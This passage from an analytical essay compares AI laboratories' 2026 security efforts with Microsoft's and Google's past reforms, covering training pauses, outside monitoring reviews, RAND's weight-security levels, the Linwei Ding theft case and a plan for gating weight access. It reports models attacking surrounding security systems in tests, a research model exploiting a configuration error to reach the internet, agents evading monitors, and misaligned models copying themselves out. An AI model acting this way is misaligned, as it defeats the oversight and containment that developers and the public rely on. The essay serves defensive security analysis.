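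To show that Astra was now safe enough to release, OpenAI cited tests designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra attempted none. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

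Later that month another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but the August work had evidently not closed every route to the internet.

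During this pause OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet, creating what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". Teams of AI agents then tested this isolation by trying to break out, and found previously unknown flaws that OpenAI fixed before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

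| Work that stopped | How long | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Most new product features at Anthropic | From early April 2026; most teams had finished by early summer | Each team met its exit criteria |
| Changes to Anthropic's RL environments | About a month from April | Rebuilt software, and a new certificate for every repaired environment |
| Outside cyber evaluations of Anthropic's unreleased models | From the July incidents; over by 31 August | New rules for testers |
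| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still stopped on 31 August | A monitor, with a manual review in some cases |
| OpenAI research that could run code or reach the internet | From July; much Astra work still stopped on 18 August | An individual check and stronger isolation |
| OpenAI's RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
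| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs to the flaws that the agents had found |

In their posts about these pauses, neither company names an executive who ordered the pauses, whereas Microsoft's memos came from Gates and Nadella. The conditions for restarting are more concrete than anything in those memos, but each company set its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them.

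### What outsiders could check

The most detailed outside check took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and required them to use its computers. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

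The researchers also could not publish freely. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Still, the summary is more than anyone outside Microsoft has published about how SFI works internally. It confirms little about the August and September measures, because the researchers assessed the monitoring as of 21 July, before most of the changes.

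Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architecture.

Both arrangements depend on the companies' consent. According to The Straits Times, AI laboratories, experts and the Trump administration have all promoted independent evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing its development, but the companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. As with the assessor that Brad Smith promised Congress, a promise of outside review is of little use until somebody can read the results. The value of these arrangements will therefore depend on how much the laboratories let their evaluators publish.

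Protecting assets can conflict with this kind of outside scrutiny. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff had asked to examine the three researchers' personal phones. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

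The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he was told he had lost it over how he communicated with them, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Balesni denied sharing company secrets. Wang wrote that the only reason she was given was accessing an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

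Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. But other employees will decide for themselves how much they can safely tell an evaluator, and evaluators will miss things if staff don't answer candidly. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces this risk somewhat because employees know in advance which subjects are off limits.

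## Where an AI laboratory differs from Microsoft and Google

A leadership move that worked at Microsoft or Google may fail at an AI laboratory if it depended on something the laboratory doesn't have. Google, for example, could move its staff off the old network partly because it owned their laptops and most of its tools already ran in a browser.

### An asset that nobody can cancel

When Microsoft cancelled its stolen signing key in June 2023, Storm-0558 lost its access to mailboxes and went back to phishing. A laboratory can't cancel stolen weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained that to run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had already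 leaked irreversibly. A stolen model falls behind as better ones appear, but it can still do as much harm as it could when it was stolen.

Weights are easier to guard than a signing key in one respect, their size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a key fits in a few lines of text, and RAND expects the size of weights to make copying them easier to notice or prevent. Limiting outgoing data can therefore protect weights, although it would not have protected Microsoft's key.

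RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them at leading AI companies, and sorted protective measures into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a second login factor | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys | – |
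| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard; few people with access | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Limits on output built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use | 8 |

These levels are based on expert judgement, not tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

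RAND's lists also cover security culture. Public support from managers for a security mindset appears at SL2, while a security team with the power to refuse compromises appears only at SL4. By this ranking, Gates's 2002 memo was an early step, and Microsoft's reviewers may never have reached the much later step of being able to overrule a vice-president.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The laboratory's research network would have no connection to outside networks. The weights would be kept on that network in enclaves, each inside a single building and running only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth would slow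 a theft even if every other control failed.

The draft is meant to make laboratories able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting because these take years to arrange. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, made their largest changes after an attack. A laboratory that waits for a theft before ordering the right chips will have lost the weights and still be years from protecting its next model.

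Some of the people involved in those episodes helped with the draft. It thanks Eric Grosse, who helped run Google's response to Aurora, and Robert Joyce, who sat on the CSRB, alongside security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic. (The thanks don't imply that any of them endorses all of it.)

### Researchers need what thieves want

Most Google employees could give up the old network without losing anything they used, but many researchers at an AI laboratory use the weights. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) needs full access to them. A laboratory that adopted SL3 would have to replace or confine that software.

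SL3 also limits how many people have each kind of access. RAND would let up to 100 people run any code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Some of the experts insisted on limits in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unjustified or infeasible. At the top two levels, the experts disagreed most about the measures likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

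OpenAI has complained that security measures delayed its research. The delays seem to be real, though the company had a reason to emphasise them because they made it look serious about security.

Laboratories may also have guarded their weights more loosely than RAND's lower levels allow. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025 published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories' researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice RAND rules out at SL2. This is one person's general impression, but it suggests that some laboratories needed to fix basic security problems before they could work on defending against spies.

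SL5 would change how laboratories train models as well as how they guard them. The draft standard requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a hand-carried disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. Microsoft's SDL slowed its engineers down, but there was never a risk that it would rule out a way of building Windows.

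### New staff and AI agents

Security habits depend partly on shared experience. Many of the Windows engineers who stopped work in 2002 had lived through Code Red and Nimda at the same company. If a laboratory doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees at the end of that year will be new and will know its earlier security crises only from training. They will also bring habits from previous employers, as Google found when new staff kept asking for a VPN they didn't need.

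RAND's SL3 offers a partial remedy, which is to require everyone to renew their access permissions. This works even if a new researcher has no interest in security. It also catches people who have changed jobs inside the company, which happens often when an organisation is growing fast.

The older systems are harder to apply to AI agents. An agent that runs on a researcher's laptop under her login passes BeyondCorp's checks on the person and the device. Her security key doesn't help, because the agent can use the session after she logs in. The logs may then attribute the agent's actions to her.

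Limiting the number of people who can access the weights doesn't limit the number of agents they run. If 100 people have access and each runs 20 agents with that access, 2,000 programs can reach the weights. RAND's idea of also capping the number of accounts or identities suits agents better, provided the laboratory gives each agent its own identity.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory. Their draft confines experiments run by AI models to areas outside the weight enclaves. They postpone measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to a later version, though they expect much of the protection against states to help against such models too. After the incidents of July 2026, the lack of specific measures looks like the most urgent gap in the draft.

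### What Linwei Ding could do despite BeyondCorp

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, after the company had moved most of its staff to BeyondCorp. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The original indictment put the number of files at more than 500, and a later one put it at more than 1,000. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

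Meanwhile, Ding was seeking business in China. A startup there offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was away to make it look as if he was at the office.

Ding's job at Google gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software, so BeyondCorp's checks would probably have let him in. The checks would have hindered an outsider who had only his password, but they don't control what an authorised reader does with a file after opening it. Uploading the files to Google's own cloud service may also have helped him avoid notice, since such uploads probably look normal on a Google engineer's computer.

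The badge trick exploited a separate weakness, because a badge reader identifies a card and not the person carrying it. Neither the badge system nor the access proxy would have raised an alarm by itself, but if Ding also logged in from China on those days, Google could in principle have caught him by comparing the badge records with the proxy's logs.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing,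 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors asked for Ding to serve nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria gave him one day less than 12 months, which was still above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding also has to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). A laboratory probably shouldn't count on penalties of this size to deter an engineer who hopes to found a company with what he takes.

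At the sentencing the judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". Twelve days earlier he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The earlier description, from August, is more worrying for a laboratory because it means a disorganised thief could keep copying for almost a year at a company known for its internal security.

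Ding took know-how rather than weights, and a control built to stop terabytes from leaving would have been unlikely to catch him. If his 1,000 files averaged one megabyte each, they came to about one gigabyte, a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that research methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass some of them on in a short conversation. It proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. A laboratory that keeps its weights in a sealed enclave may still lose the methods for making the next model, and protecting those methods requires restricting what colleagues tell each other.

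### Who plays the angry customer

In 2001 Microsoft's customers had infected computers, and Gartner advised them to consider leaving. The theft of an AI laboratory's model weights doesn't anger customers in the same way, because the service keeps working and they may never learn of the theft. Most of the harm falls on people later attacked with the stolen model, and few of them will have a contract with the laboratory to cancel.

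The laboratory still has commercial reasons to prevent theft. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense. But a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security if the public bears most of the damage. RAND similarly warns that one security team's private view of the risks can affect people far outside the company.

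Governments are the most likely to take on the role that Microsoft's customers played in 2001. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a capable state, and suggest that laboratories may need government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level. The Security Level 5 task force brings together laboratory executives, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

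None of these groups can yet put as much pressure on a laboratory as a large customer could put on Microsoft. The task force, for example, aims to prepare laboratories to adopt SL5 if they choose to, and it tries to be sensitive to competition and the need for speed. The pressure on a laboratory is stronger when its model breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim can complain publicly, as Hugging Face did. That may partly explain why the laboratories' largest pauses in 2026 concerned their models' conduct.

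### The advantages of a young company

Laboratories also have some advantages over the Microsoft and Google of those years. Microsoft's neglected consumer login system was more than 20 years old, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has anything that old. A young company can build its networks on zero trust from the start, whereas Google spent about 13 years moving its employees off its old network.

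An AI laboratory can also buy much of its security from other companies. RAND writes that organisations gain a range of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and that storing weights in a standard cloud provider's data centres meets its SL2 requirement for physical security. At SL1, it advises companies to rely on existing security products because tools built in-house are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

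This help is less useful against more capable attackers. At SL3 the laboratory needs machines it doesn't share with other organisations, and RAND doubts that off-the-shelf products can protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A customer also depends on the provider's security practices. The State Department rented its email service from Microsoft and could not have rotated Microsoft's signing key, however good its own security culture was.

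New code can also be unsafe. RAND lists flaws in machine-learning software as a separate way for attackers to reach a model's weights, and cites the December 2022 compromise of a component used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Anthropic's security drive in spring 2026 was partly a response to how quickly its own teams were adding infrastructure. A young company therefore has the most advantage with logins and networks, and only if it sets them up before its researchers come to depend on open access.

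Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works within the defences of an older company. It should benefit from Google's experience with device checks and security keys, particularly against outsiders with stolen passwords. The Ding case suggests that those defences may be less effective against insiders, though the files in that case concerned Google's computing infrastructure, not DeepMind's models. A better way to compare DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would be to count how many people at each can copy the weights of its best model, and how many approvals each person needs.

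### What five moves relied on

Microsoft's work stoppage relied on a plan that specialists had prepared in advance and on customers who would wait for the next version of Windows. Laboratories can prepare such a plan, and their pauses in 2026 show that they can stop for weeks. It is more doubtful that their customers would wait, because a customer can switch to another company's model much more easily than a business in 2002 could replace Windows. A laboratory would therefore find it hard to spend as long on a security update as Microsoft spent on the one for Windows XP, which took more than a year.

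The release gate in the SDL worked because boxed software did most of its harm after it shipped. A model is worth stealing as soon as training produces it, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during pre-release model tests. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a model's value to come from research inside the laboratory, not from serving customers. A laboratory therefore needs gates before a large training run and before internal use, when no launch date forces anyone to hold a review.

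Changing a default works only if the company controls the setting and most people don't need the feature it turns off. A laboratory controls its computing clusters at least as firmly as Google controlled its laptops, and few training jobs need the open internet, so it can block outgoing traffic by default. It can't block access to model weights for people who study or fine-tune models, because they need the weights, so their default has to be a safer kind of access.

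The pay rule depends on the amount at stake being large enough to matter beside an executive's shares, and on failures coming to light before the company pays the bonus. Microsoft barely meets either condition. A laboratory that pays its leaders mostly in shares will also have trouble with the first, and it may do worse than Microsoft on the second, because the most capable intruders, according to RAND, usually go undiscovered for years. The rule would work better for things that managers can see every quarter, such as how many people still have permission to copy weights.

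The CSRB's review was informative because the board could compare several companies, had Microsoft's cooperation and published its findings. AI laboratories have let in outside evaluators, but each laboratory controls what they may see or publish. RAND would give outside reviewers more access. At SL2 it requires an accredited outside firm to test the defences, and at SL3 it requires an elite team that can read the design and code and also tests what an insider could do. Money and expertise are unlikely to be the obstacle, so a laboratory could meet this condition once its leaders agreed to publication and to a reviewer who also examines their competitors.

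### Moving one team behind an interface

Suppose 40 researchers work on a model with two terabytes of weights, and any of them can copy the weights to any research machine. The laboratory wants them to use a controlled interface instead. It can follow Google's order of steps, but with some changes, because a single exception could expose the whole model.

1. **Build the restricted system first.** Engineers put a copy of the weights on dedicated machines and offer RAND's three kinds of access. For fine-tuning, researchers send data in and receive the model's results and the corrections they need, but never the weights. For unusual experiments, they run their own code on a server that limits how much comes out. For work that needs everything, they go to a room with an isolated computer and take no devices in or out.
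2. **Record who uses the weights.** For a month or two, the laboratory logs every program that reads them, including agents and forgotten scripts. It also searches its machines for copies.
3. **Simulate the new rules.** A program marks each job that the interface would have refused, but doesn't block it. Researchers and engineers then rewrite the common ones.
4. **Enforce the rules on the old system.** Google let employees switch enforcement off if something broke. Here a second person should approve that, because the job that fails may be the one that copies the model.
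5. **Move people who are ready.** Google's threshold of 99.9% compliant traffic is too loose for weights, since the one request in a thousand that breaks the rules could be a full copy. Somebody should examine each remaining exception before the researcher moves.
6. **Make the interface the default.** Google reached this stage late. A laboratory can do it sooner by putting its next model only behind the interface, which also gives researchers a reason to move.
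7. **Close the old route.** Each exception gets an owner, an expiry date and an executive who has to renew it.

Engineers have to design the interface carefully. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. A researcher can call it repeatedly until they have all the weights.

RAND suggests limiting output to one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. It also advises laboratories to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of a model's data or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. A tenth of this model's data is 200 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need almost 17 years to take that much, but an intruder who controlled all 40 accounts would need only five months.

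RAND also gives a stricter example, in which the data leaving in a year must total less than 1% of the weights' size. For this model the limit would be 20 gigabytes, but 40 researchers using their full quotas would take out 480. To stay under 1%, the laboratory would have to cut each researcher's quota to about 42 megabytes a month. That is plenty for charts and summary figures but far too little for large recordings of the model's internal activity, so interpretability researchers would have to analyse those recordings on the server or use the isolated room.

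These researchers are like the Google staff whose tools never worked with BeyondCorp, so the project needs money and an executive sponsor until every researcher has moved. The laboratory then has to delete the old copies, because an intruder who finds one can bypass the interface.
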